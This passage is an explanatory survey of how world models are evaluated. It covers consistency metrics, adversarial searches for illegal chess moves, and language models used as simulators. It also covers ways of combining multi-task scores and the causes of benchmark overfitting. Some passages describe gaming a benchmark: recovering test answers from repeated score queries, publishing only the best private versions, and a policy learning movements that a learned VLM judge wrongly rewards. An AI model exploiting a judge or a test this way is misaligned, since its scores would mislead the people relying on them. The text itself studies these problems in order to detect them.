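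The researchers also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, which measured how often a model judged the same new statements possible after two sets of clues with the same implications. The other seven models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models are now old, and the metric is strict, because one inconsistent judgement among five statements means failure. If a model judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass only about 37% of the time. A low score therefore shows inconsistency, but the model may still have learned a good deal about the puzzle.

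### From orbits to forces

A model that has learned the rules of a domain should be able to reuse them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training models on new tasks with very little data. Many functions fit a small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of them over others. If a model organises a domain by its true state, then in a new task it should give the same answer for sequences that lead to the same state.

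For domains with a finite number of states, the researchers gave each state a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the model on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 datasets and checked whether the model gave new sequences the same label when they shared a state, and different labels often enough when they didn't. This applies the ideas of compression and distinction to how a model learns.

Their main experiment concerned planets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of orbits accurately, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also explained them and applied to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

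They then adapted it to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law makes this proportional to the two masses divided by the square of the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

When the model received the correct forces for 1% of the observations from our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers next trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including:

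F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas left out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were adequate. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one physical law. The formulas are strong evidence that its predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it used five other laws, because symbolic regression will return some formula even for predictions that are mostly noise.

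The researchers also tested the language models o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and ten of its 450 force values, without being told that these were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the experiment covered only five solar systems.

An experiment with Othello gave a clue to what sequence models learn instead. When researchers trained a model to output the full board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Value equivalence would permit these errors, since the model had recovered enough of the board for its original task.

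The orbit result may depend on how the transformer received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the model's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Its representation of space was still distorted after training, which makes it hard to measure distance reliably and therefore to calculate gravity.

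Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to make the model less sensitive to its own errors. With a long history of positions, the transformer fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of force, so transformers can probably learn such a law. However, their simulated orbits all had the same gravitational strength, and they chose the short history because they knew that Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions. A scientist studying an unknown law would not know how much history to use.

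### Searching for illegal chess moves

Average accuracy can also hide positions where a model breaks the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) look for such positions in chess. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal reply proves the model unsound.

In their tests, an attacker plays white and the model plays black. The attacker may make only legal moves, and it wins if the model makes an illegal one. The strongest attack picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The researchers compared it with weaker attacks and with white moves chosen at random or by the model itself.

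They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using three collections of random games and three of games between people or chess programs. Each attack started from 1,000 openings taken from the model's training data. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but none was sound. These are the results for two models trained to predict the next token:

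| How white chose its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% |
| By the model itself | 17% | 29% |
| Strongest attack | 97% | about 39% |

The percentages are the share of games in which the model eventually made an illegal move.

More training games made the models more robust. Training on human games also appeared to help, but much of that advantage depended on familiar positions. The strongest attack on the human-game model succeeded 67% of the time after 20 random opening moves and 86% after 60, which is still lower than the random-game model's 97%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good play learns to favour a few sensible moves, which usually keep the game close to its training data. The study doesn't clearly repeat the advantage that random data had in navigation and Othello, though its set of random games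 was smaller.

Training models to predict all the legal moves in a position, instead of the one that a player chose, had mixed effects. Balogh and Jelasity found that it made models trained on random games more robust during games of ordinary length. But many models trained this way became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so their final failure rates were higher. When white moved at random, the model trained on human games failed in 91% of games under this objective, compared with 11% under next-token prediction. Legal moves don't depend on how long a game has lasted, so the sudden decline suggests that the models hadn't learned the rules in a general form.

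### Reading the state inside a network

A model may have learned more than its outputs show. Researchers can check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as which piece is on a chess square, from the network's internal activations. In the taxi study, probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, even in the models that failed when detours were added. Those models contained information about location despite their poor compression scores.

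A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In the chess study, one attack chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible, and it was often less effective than random moves at forcing illegal moves. When it did force an illegal move from the models trained on the three largest collections, the board read by the probe allowed that move only 2% to 19% of the time. The information needed to reject the move was usually available, but the network predicted it anyway. Training a network to predict both the board and the next move also made almost no difference to soundness.

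Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted play little causal role in most of the models. Their probes read only the last layer, so the board states could still have influenced the calculation in earlier layers. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained Othello-GPT in 2023, argued that the board state their probes read did affect its predictions. Both findings can be right because they concern different networks and games. The Othello network trained on synthetic games also did well on the sequence metrics, so the internal and external evidence agree for that network.

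Earlier work on Othello found that probes gave different results when they labelled pieces by colour than when they labelled them as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher looked for the right information in the wrong form.

To test whether a model uses its internal representation of the board, a researcher can change the representation of one square and see whether the predicted moves change to match. If they do, that is stronger evidence of a world model than an accurate probe alone. But information that the network doesn't use doesn't help a user who needs legal moves, just as unused physical knowledge inside a video generator doesn't help its users.

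### Language models as simulators of text environments

A language model can also serve as an explicit world model if someone asks it to predict in words what an action will do. Given "open the drawer", the model might reply that the drawer is open and contains a key. An agent can then try out actions in this simulated environment.

*LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 31 text environments, with tasks such as washing clothes and forging a key. The models had to predict whether a sequence of actions would complete the task. Accuracy fell as the models had to simulate more of the sequence, but a few critical steps affected accuracy more than the sequence's length did. All the test sequences succeeded, so a model that always predicted success could have done well. The researchers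 acknowledge that this severely limits what the test shows about planning.

In a more thorough study, *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate five environments. For four of these, they used recordings of GPT-4o acting in the environment, including failed attempts, as training data. For the fifth, StableToolBench, they used an existing public dataset. They counted a prediction as correct only if both the text of the next state and the success signal matched exactly.

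| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household tasks | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld: science experiments | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld: text adventures | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop: online shopping | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench: use of software tools | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

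Exact matching can mark a correct prediction wrong when the same state can be described in several ways, as in TextWorld. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the trained models received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. Their high scores show that they learned how actions change a known state, which is easier than working out a hidden one.

Li and colleagues then let agents act inside the trained models and replayed the same actions in the real environments. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's normal success rate. For the Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the model had to generate search results. Starting the model from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1.

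The ratio was often lower for weaker agents, whose actions differed more from the GPT-4o recordings. In one SciWorld experiment, replacing GPT-4o's recordings with the same number from four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Robot models have the same problem with policies unlike those in their training data.

The study also tested a simple form of planning. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so the agent first used the world model to predict whether the purchase would succeed. If the model predicted failure, the agent kept shopping.

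| Agent | No checks | Up to 4 checks | Up to 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 33.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents in the study did better with checks than without, regardless of how many checks were allowed. But judging from the percentages, each agent probably attempted only about 100 to 200 tasks, so gains of two or three points could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show how much the quality of the predictions contributed, because even a check that rejected purchases at random would give the agent more time to shop. Most agents did worse when allowed up to 50 checks than when allowed fewer. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and take it further from the situations the world model can predict.

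These results show that a language model can be a useful simulator, but not that it has learned one consistent set of rules. A compression test would add direct evidence on whether it has. The tester could use two different sequences of actions to put a key in a drawer, then check whether the model makes the same predictions about the drawer after each.

### When an incomplete model is enough

Critics can fairly object that few uses require all the rules. The random-walk taxi model failed half of its compression tests but still produced valid routes 97% of the time when detours replaced half its turns. In the 2025 study, an Othello transformer with a weak inductive bias towards the board still benefited from its original training. After further training, it correctly identified which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch. One theorem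 holds that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, but a particular task may need only part of it.

The shortest-path taxi model shows the limit of this argument. It worked well enough on trips without detours, and ordinary route tests did not reveal that a single wrong turn would make it fail. A team can accept an incomplete model if its decision contract excludes detours, but to claim that the model has learned the map, the team needs evidence from the compression and distinction metrics. Failures on those metrics can also suggest which practical tests to run next.

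A similar objection applies to the chess attacks, because no ordinary opponent can see the model's probabilities and steer it towards an illegal move. For the model trained on random games, the attack raised the failure rate from 17% to 97%, so the higher figure is weak evidence about ordinary play. But the model trained on human games made an illegal move in 29% of games when it chose the moves for both sides, compared with about 39% under attack, so most of its failures didn't need an adversary.

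Rare errors also matter more when a planner uses the model, because planners tend to favour actions that the model overrates. A chess program that used such a model to simulate both players could choose its move because of one illegal move in the simulation that appeared to win the game.

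## Combining results from many tasks

A model tested on lifting cups, opening drawers, folding towels and pouring water has four scores, but anyone choosing between two models will want a single score for each. To get it, the tester has to choose a common scale, a weight for each task and a rule for averaging, and these choices can determine which model ranks first.

### Scales and weights

An accuracy means little without a baseline, so testers usually rescale each task between two reference points:

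normalised score = (score − low) / (high − low)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the convention for Atari games, where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an average person scores 1. The cup team can set 0 at the accuracy of always predicting a lift and 1 at 100% accuracy. On familiar cups, the team's model was right 97% of the time and this baseline 95%, so the model's normalised score is (97 − 95)/(100 − 95), or 0.40. On altered commands, the figures were 82% and 30%, which gives 0.74. Across the team's five test sets, raw accuracy averages 85%, but the normalised score averages only 0.41.

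Rescaling also magnifies random variation, most of all when the baseline is close to the ceiling. One more wrong prediction in 200 reaches lowers the normalised score by 0.10 on familiar cups but by only 0.007 on altered commands. It is safer to report a test with such a high baseline separately than to include it in the overall score.

Some reference points are a matter of judgement. Duan and colleagues set 8 decibels to 0 and 30 decibels to 1 for the PSNR part of their appearance score. When they halved that range, the average appearance score fell by 6.7 points, but the ranking of their seven models hardly changed.

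Weighting every task equally is also a choice. If a benchmark has ten lifting tasks and one pouring task, a plain average gives lifting ten times the weight of pouring. Averaging within each task family first, and then across families, prevents this. If the decision contract includes the expected share of each kind of work the robot will do, those shares are better weights, as long as the team fixes them before seeing any results.

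### Which average to report

Suppose the cup team tests two models on 250 trials in each of four families, and counts how often each model predicts the outcome correctly:

| | Lifting | Drawers | Towels | Pouring | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 92% | 84% | 70% | 54% | 75% | 77% | 54% |
| Model H | 88% | 76% | 74% | 70% | 77% | 75% | 70% |

Model H does better on the mean and Model G on the median. Both margins are small enough to be due to chance, but the 16-point difference in the worst task family is too large for that.

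The mean suits a team that expects to use every task family and cares about total performance. But one extreme score can dominate it. This often happens in Atari, where an agent may score many times the human average on a single game. The median avoids this problem, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that it would not change if the scores on nearly half the tasks were zero.

They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. To compare it with the median, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. The median was still very uncertain with 50 training runs, though published comparisons had mostly used between three and 20. The interquartile mean was much less uncertain. It works well with many tasks and few runs of each, but if the tasks form four families of equal size, it can discard the whole of the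 worst one. It would equal the median if computed from the four family scores in the table.

A team that promises a model will work in every family should report its worst result. If readers have different uses in mind, a performance profile is better because it gives the share of results above each possible score. For example, Model G exceeds 80% in two of the four families and Model H in one, but H exceeds 60% in all four and G in only three. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) calls it stochastic dominance when one model's profile is never below another's. In that case, the mean, median and worst result can't favour the model with the lower profile. The profiles of G and H cross, so their ranking can depend on which of these measures is used.

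### Rank changes in WorldOracle

The length of the test can change a ranking as well, as the averages for the AgiBot G2 robot showed earlier. Duan and colleagues also report 95% intervals, which show how much of that change could be luck:

| Model | First 30 seconds | Rank | Full episode | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 ± 1.3 | 1 | 63.3 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 ± 1.2 | 2 | 26.6 ± 0.7 | 5 |
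| DreamDojo | 50.6 ± 1.4 | 3 | 27.1 ± 0.9 | 4 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 4 | 30.4 ± 1.3 | 3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 ± 1.3 | 5 | 35.0 ± 1.0 | 2 |

The four models behind GE-Sim 2.0 rank in exactly the reverse order on full episodes as in the first 30 seconds, but only part of that reversal is certain. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 is clearly second, but the intervals of the other three overlap. On full episodes, IRASim is clearly second and Ctrl-World clearly third, while DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 are too close to separate. The data therefore support the narrower claim that Cosmos 3 fell from second to joint last and IRASim rose from a three-way tie to second. Cosmos 3 stayed second up to 60 seconds, and IRASim overtook it at 70.

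Overlapping intervals are only a rough check, because comparing two models episode by episode could reveal a difference even when their intervals overlap. The published intervals also leave out how much a model's score would change if its developers retrained it, because they come from resampling the test episodes.

The model with the highest overall score isn't always the best at predicting outcomes. On full episodes with the YAM robot, GE-Sim 2.0 led Cosmos 3 overall by 51.2 to 37.8, but Cosmos 3 scored 62.9 ± 2.5 for physical state correctness against 49.4 ± 3.2 for GE-Sim 2.0, a gap too large to be luck. On the 60 episodes that a policy generated, GE-Sim 2.0 led IRASim overall by 64.7 to 48.7, but IRASim scored higher for physical state, 62.2 to 57.0. That lead could be luck, because the intervals for physical state are about ±7 points.

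The overall score gives a third of the weight to physical state and the rest to position and appearance. On YAM, Cosmos 3 would overtake GE-Sim 2.0 if physical state counted for more than about two-thirds. A team that only wants to estimate success rates might well choose a weight that high. On the policy-generated episodes, IRASim would take the lead only if physical state counted for more than about 84%, so the overall leader there depends less on the weights.

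### Why 1,000 trials may be only four tests of breadth

Model G's 75% score comes from 1,000 trials. If these were independent trials of one kind, the 95% interval would be 72.3% to 77.7%. But 250 of them are pouring trials that share the same physics, and a model that can't predict how water moves will get many of those wrong for the same reason. The pouring trials give a precise estimate of how well the model predicts pouring, but almost no information about how well it predicts towel folding.

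Between-family variation is how much a model's true score differs from one family to another. With F families, n trials in each and equal weights, the variance of the overall score is:

σ_b² / F + σ_w² / (Fn)

Here σ_b² is the variance between families and σ_w² is the average variance between trials within a family. For Model G, σ_b is about 16.5 percentage points after removing the part due to chance, so the first term is about 68 squared points and the second about 1.7. Running ten times as many trials in the same four families would reduce the second term to 0.17 but leave the first unchanged. The 1,000 trials provide about as much evidence about families in general as 27 independent trials would.

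A tester can see this by drawing four families at random from the four tested, allowing repeats, and calculating the mean over all the trials in each draw. One draw might contain pouring twice and no lifting. The middle 95% of the means from the 256 equally likely draws runs from 61.5% to 88%, almost five times the width of the first interval. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because four families are too few to measure the variation well. A standard correction for small samples gives roughly 48% to 100%.

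The narrow interval is right if the contract covers only these four families. The wide one is right if the four stand for a larger set of families and represent it fairly. Agarwal and colleagues resample the training runs within each task and keep the tasks fixed, while Duan and colleagues resample episodes from the same four tasks. Both methods therefore measure how much a score would change with more data from the same tasks.

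A comparison of two models should use the same resampled task families for both, so that a hard family affects both scores. Model H's performance ranges from 8 points behind Model G on drawers to 16 points ahead on pouring, so its average lead of two points is weak evidence that it would also lead on other families.

### Diversity and stability

More varied task families give better evidence of breadth, but they can make the ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, analysed this problem by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores, and ordinal if it uses only each task's ranking of the models. Ordinal benchmarks avoid the problem of combining scores measured on different scales. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) introduced a set of voting rules for benchmarks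 as one response to the assumption that scores from different tasks are comparable.

Ordinal benchmarks have a different problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1950, proves that with three or more models no ordinal rule can always produce a consistent ranking and also meet these conditions:

- No single task decides every comparison.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
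- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The rule works for every possible set of task rankings.

Many benchmarks violate the third condition because they rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R, to which they add a fourth, S:

| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking with S |
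|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S arrives, P and Q tie with ten wins each. Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats it on six, so Q now leads by 19 wins to 16, although no task has changed its order of P and Q. (The paper prints 17 wins for P, but its rankings give 16.)

To measure diversity, Zhang and Hardt add up each model's ranks over all the tasks and see how far these totals differ:

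W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number of models, and Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. In the example before S is added, the totals are 17, 17 and 20, so Σ is 6 and W is about 0.96.

They measure sensitivity by searching for the supposedly irrelevant change that alters the ranking most. For ordinal benchmarks, they add weaker models and check the order of the top 20%. For cardinal ones, they replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, which is equivalent to reducing the task's weight. An unreliable VLM judge has a similar effect. The judge described earlier, which accepted 95% of lifts and 30% of misses,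 would shrink every difference in success rate to 65% of its real size. If it judged only the pouring videos, pouring would count for less than its stated weight.

When the researchers measured sensitivity as the share of model pairs that changed order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 across seven cardinal benchmarks of language and vision models and artificial ones included for comparison. Across 11 ordinal benchmarks, the correlation was 0.61. OpenLLM, a varied collection of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its model pairs could be reversed. SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs could be reversed.

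These are worst cases, and the search could cut a task's weight to about 1% of its original value, a change few people would call irrelevant. But even when the researchers kept at least half of each task's answers intact, so no task lost more than half its weight, they could still reverse the order of 13% of OpenLLM's model pairs and move one model through 45% of the ranking. Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a benchmark, because a benchmark that repeats one task 100 times would be perfectly stable.

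*Beyond Arrow*, a reply by Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), argues that Arrow's last condition is unrealistic because real rankings follow patterns. It recommends comparing two models at a time and preferring the one that wins on most criteria. Adding a third model can't change that result. However, this method can produce a cycle, as in the example above, where P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven and R beats P on five. The paper proves that cycles can't occur under certain conditions, such as when any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models.

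They tested this on a language benchmark with 57 subjects, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. For small sets of models, majority voting produced a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. However, four of the six measures were versions of accuracy. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure fell to 80.8%, so consistency was again harder to get when the criteria differed. If a cycle remains, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it.

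However, majority voting ignores the size of each difference. In the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, DreamDojo beats Cosmos 3 on two of the three measures, so majority voting would rank it higher. But one of those wins is by 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty, while Cosmos 3 wins the third measure by 13 points.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) extends the election analogy by treating developers who train on a benchmark's own datasets as manipulating the vote.

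### A reporting form

No averaging rule removes these problems, so a team should publish enough detail for readers to calculate their own average. Teams should take particular care with missing results. Only two of the five AgiBot G2 models generate all three camera views. If each model's score were the average of its available measures, Ctrl-World would rise from fourth to third in the ranking for the first 30 seconds because it has a multi-view score. Duan and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate ranking for multi-view models. Their policy-generated episodes also include no drawer task, so an average over those episodes covers three tasks instead of four.

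For Model G, a completed form might look like this:

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Results per family, with 95% intervals | Lifting 92% ± 3, drawers 84% ± 5, towels 70% ± 6, pouring 54% ± 6 |
| Worst family | Pouring |
| Weights | One quarter per family, fixed before testing |
| Overall score | 75% |
| Interval for these four families | 72% to 78% |
| Interval when resampling families | 61.5% to 88%, probably too narrow |
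| Missing results | 12 pouring rollouts crashed and count as wrong; excluding them would raise pouring to 57% |

If Model H's results were reported in the same form, a café whose robot spends 70% of its time pouring and 10% on each of the other task families could reweight both models' results to match. Model G would then score 62% and Model H 73%, a gap of 11 points, compared with two points between their published means.

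## Finding out whether a score is overfitted to the benchmark

Model G's 75% could still be too high, even if the team reports every family and every missing result. A score is overfitted to a benchmark if part of it comes from gains that don't carry over to new tests of the same ability. Honest developers can cause this without noticing. Suppose the cup team publishes 300 recorded reaches as a benchmark, and other groups compete to predict which of them lift the cup. A group's score can rise above its model's real ability in five ways:

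| Cause | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Test data in training | The group downloads robot videos in bulk, and some of the 300 reaches are among them | Test the model on reaches recorded after its training ended |
| Repeated tuning on the same test | The group keeps each change to its model that raises the score on the 300 reaches | Test it on new reaches at the same table |
| Reporting the best of many attempts | The group trains 20 copies from different random starts and reports only the top score | Ask for all 20 scores, or retest the chosen copy |
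| Adapting to a judge's weaknesses | The model learns to blur the gripper, which the VLM judge mistakes for a lift | Have people or another judge score the same videos |
| Training for a narrow setting | The group trains only on videos of that arm at that table | Test it on another arm or table |

Contamination, the presence of test data in the training data, has the simplest effect on a score. If a model has memorised 60 of 300 test outcomes and is right about half of the others, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. Removing those 60 would correct the score to 50%, but the tester has to know which ones they are, and developers who train on millions of internet videos often can't list them.

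Contamination can also be indirect. Ma and colleagues built both the WMBench benchmark and a world model, GigaWorld-1, which they report beats strong rivals by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement with real trials. They kept the recorded test episodes out of training, but they say the training data include videos that teams generated for the WMBench competition. If those teams started from the opening images of test episodes, as entrants usually do, GigaWorld-1 may have trained on generated versions of the test scenes. A breakdown of the 12,980 hours of training data doesn't list the competition videos, so their share may be tiny.

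### The best of many equal entries

Reporting only the best attempt inflates a score even if every attempt is honest. For a model with true accuracy p, the standard error of its score on n independent cases is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/300) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

Suppose 100 groups enter the cup competition, every model has a true accuracy of 50%, and the models make their mistakes independently. The highest of 100 values from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 57%, although it is no better than the other 99. The expected excess depends on the number of entries and the size of the test:

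| Equal entries | Excess with 300 cases | Excess with 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |

Real entries rarely meet these assumptions. Many groups start from the same video generator, so their models tend to fail on the same reaches. If any two entries' scores had a correlation of 0.75, the excess for 100 entries would halve to 3.6 points. The excess would also be smaller if one model were much better than the rest, because that model would usually win without much luck. The excess is largest when the leading models are close, so a narrow win in a large competition is weak evidence of a better model. More than 100 teams entered the WMBench competition, whose test set contains two hours of recordings.

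### Learning the answers from the scores

An entrant who uses each score to plan the next attempt can do much better than the luckiest of 100 entries. Suppose the benchmark accepts a list of predictions and returns its accuracy. The entrant submits 100 lists of random guesses, reverses every prediction in the lists that scored below 50%, and then takes the majority prediction for each reach. These majority predictions will be right about 68% of the time on those 300 reaches, because each list is now slightly better than chance on them and taking the majority combines the small advantages. On new reaches they would be right 50% of the time, because the entrant has no model.

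Few groups would do this on purpose. But a developer who keeps every small change that raises the test score and drops every one that lowers it is using the scores in a similar way. The harm is probably smaller, since most changes to a real model aren't random.

### New test sets for ImageNet

Machine-learning researchers long assumed that such tuning had spoiled their most popular benchmarks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which measure whether a model can name the object in a photograph. Developers had competed on the same test images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran both old and recent models on them.

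Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, the researchers divided the change into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the error rate, S is the old test set, S′ is the new one, and D and D′ are the larger populations of images that the two sets represent. The first bracket measures the effect of adapting models to the old test, the second measures the difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third measures chance variation from drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one percentage point, so the cause had to be adaptation or difficulty.

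If adaptation were the main cause, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to build on. In fact, the order of the models hardly changed, and those with higher original scores generally lost less. Straight lines fitted the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

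According to the first line, two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old CIFAR-10 images would score about 79% and 88% on the new ones. The better model's lead would grow from five points to more than eight.

An experiment with image selection supported the explanation based on difficulty. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how often paid workers had picked each image as an example of its class. On the images that workers picked most often, the models averaged 2.1 points above their accuracy on the original test. On a set that matched the original test's pick rates, they averaged 11.8 points below it. The choice among correctly labelled images changed accuracy by about 14 points, so a lower score on a new test does not by itself prove overfitting.

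These results are evidence against severe overfitting, but they don't rule out milder kinds. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. The steep lines are also weaker evidence because harder images alone could produce them. Suppose the new images are harder and lower every model's score by half a standard deviation on a bell-curve scale. Models at 90% and 95% would then fall to about 78% and 87%, almost the same as on the CIFAR-10 line. Some overfitting in the better models could therefore have made the line less steep without bringing its slope below 1.

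Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much reuse did so little harm. Researchers may have paid attention only to clear improvements, which limits how much they can learn from the test. The models that people actually tried may also have been too similar for one of them to fit the test images by luck. (Many of the CIFAR-10 models did make the same mistakes.)

The large test set probably helped too. ImageNet's original validation set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of only 0.18 points, and the best of 100 equally good models would gain less than half a point by luck. On the 300 reaches, the best of 100 would gain seven points. The reassuring result from ImageNet therefore may not apply to world-model benchmarks, most of which have far fewer test cases.

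### Private versions on a language-model leaderboard

Developers can distort a ranking by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. A few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period.

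In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On Chatbot Arena, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The researchers also entered multiple versions on the real leaderboard, and report that this can bring an advantage even when the underlying models are identical. An advantage gained from identical models can only come from luck, although a company that picks the best of ten different versions may well get a better model too.

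The study concerns language models and human votes, so its 100-point figure doesn't measure the size of the effect for robot video. The same problem could still arise there, since a developer could train ten versions of a world model and submit only the best to a benchmark such as WorldArena. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

### Possible overfitting in world models

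Direct evidence about overfitting in world models is scarce, partly because the WorldOracle, WorldArena and WMBench benchmarks all date from 2026 and developers have had little time to tune models on them.

Ma and colleagues claim that training only on recordings similar to the test can overfit a world model to a narrow robot setting. They trained a small video model on their own robot recordings, which were the closest match to WMBench, and then repeated the training with extra data. Adding recordings from AgiBot robots raised the published average of seven video metrics from 0.565 to 0.594. Adding general videos of physical events raised it to 0.614.

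One metric explains these gains. Photometric consistency, which correlated negatively with WMBench's human score, nearly doubled in both cases. Leaving it out changes the result:

| Training data | Photometric consistency | Average of the other six metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Own robot recordings | 0.319 | 0.619 |
| With AgiBot recordings | 0.622 | 0.589 |
| With general physical videos | 0.626 | 0.612 |

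On the other six metrics, the model trained only on the narrow data did best. Ma and colleagues may still be right about overfitting, but this experiment can't show it, because they tested all three models in the setting that the narrow data came from. To check for overfitting, they would have to test the same models on another laboratory's robot. The experiment is better evidence that a developer who chose training data by the seven-metric average would be optimising for a flaw in the metric.

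A learned judge creates a similar risk. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), which introduced WorldOracle's leading model, describes a "world judge", a VLM that decides whether each generated frame shows a completed task. The judge rewards policies as they train inside the model and can also score them afterwards. A policy could therefore learn movements that the judge wrongly accepts and then get a high score from it. The paper also reports gains on real robots, which a policy could not achieve by fooling the judge.

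### GE-Sim 2.0's lead on another robot

WorldOracle provides the most informative case, because it tests the same models on two robots. GE-Sim 2.0 leads by a wide margin on the AgiBot G2 but by much less on YAM. This table gives its lead over the best rival on each measure:

| Measure | Lead on AgiBot G2 | Lead on YAM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, first 30 seconds | 19.9 points | 6.8 points |
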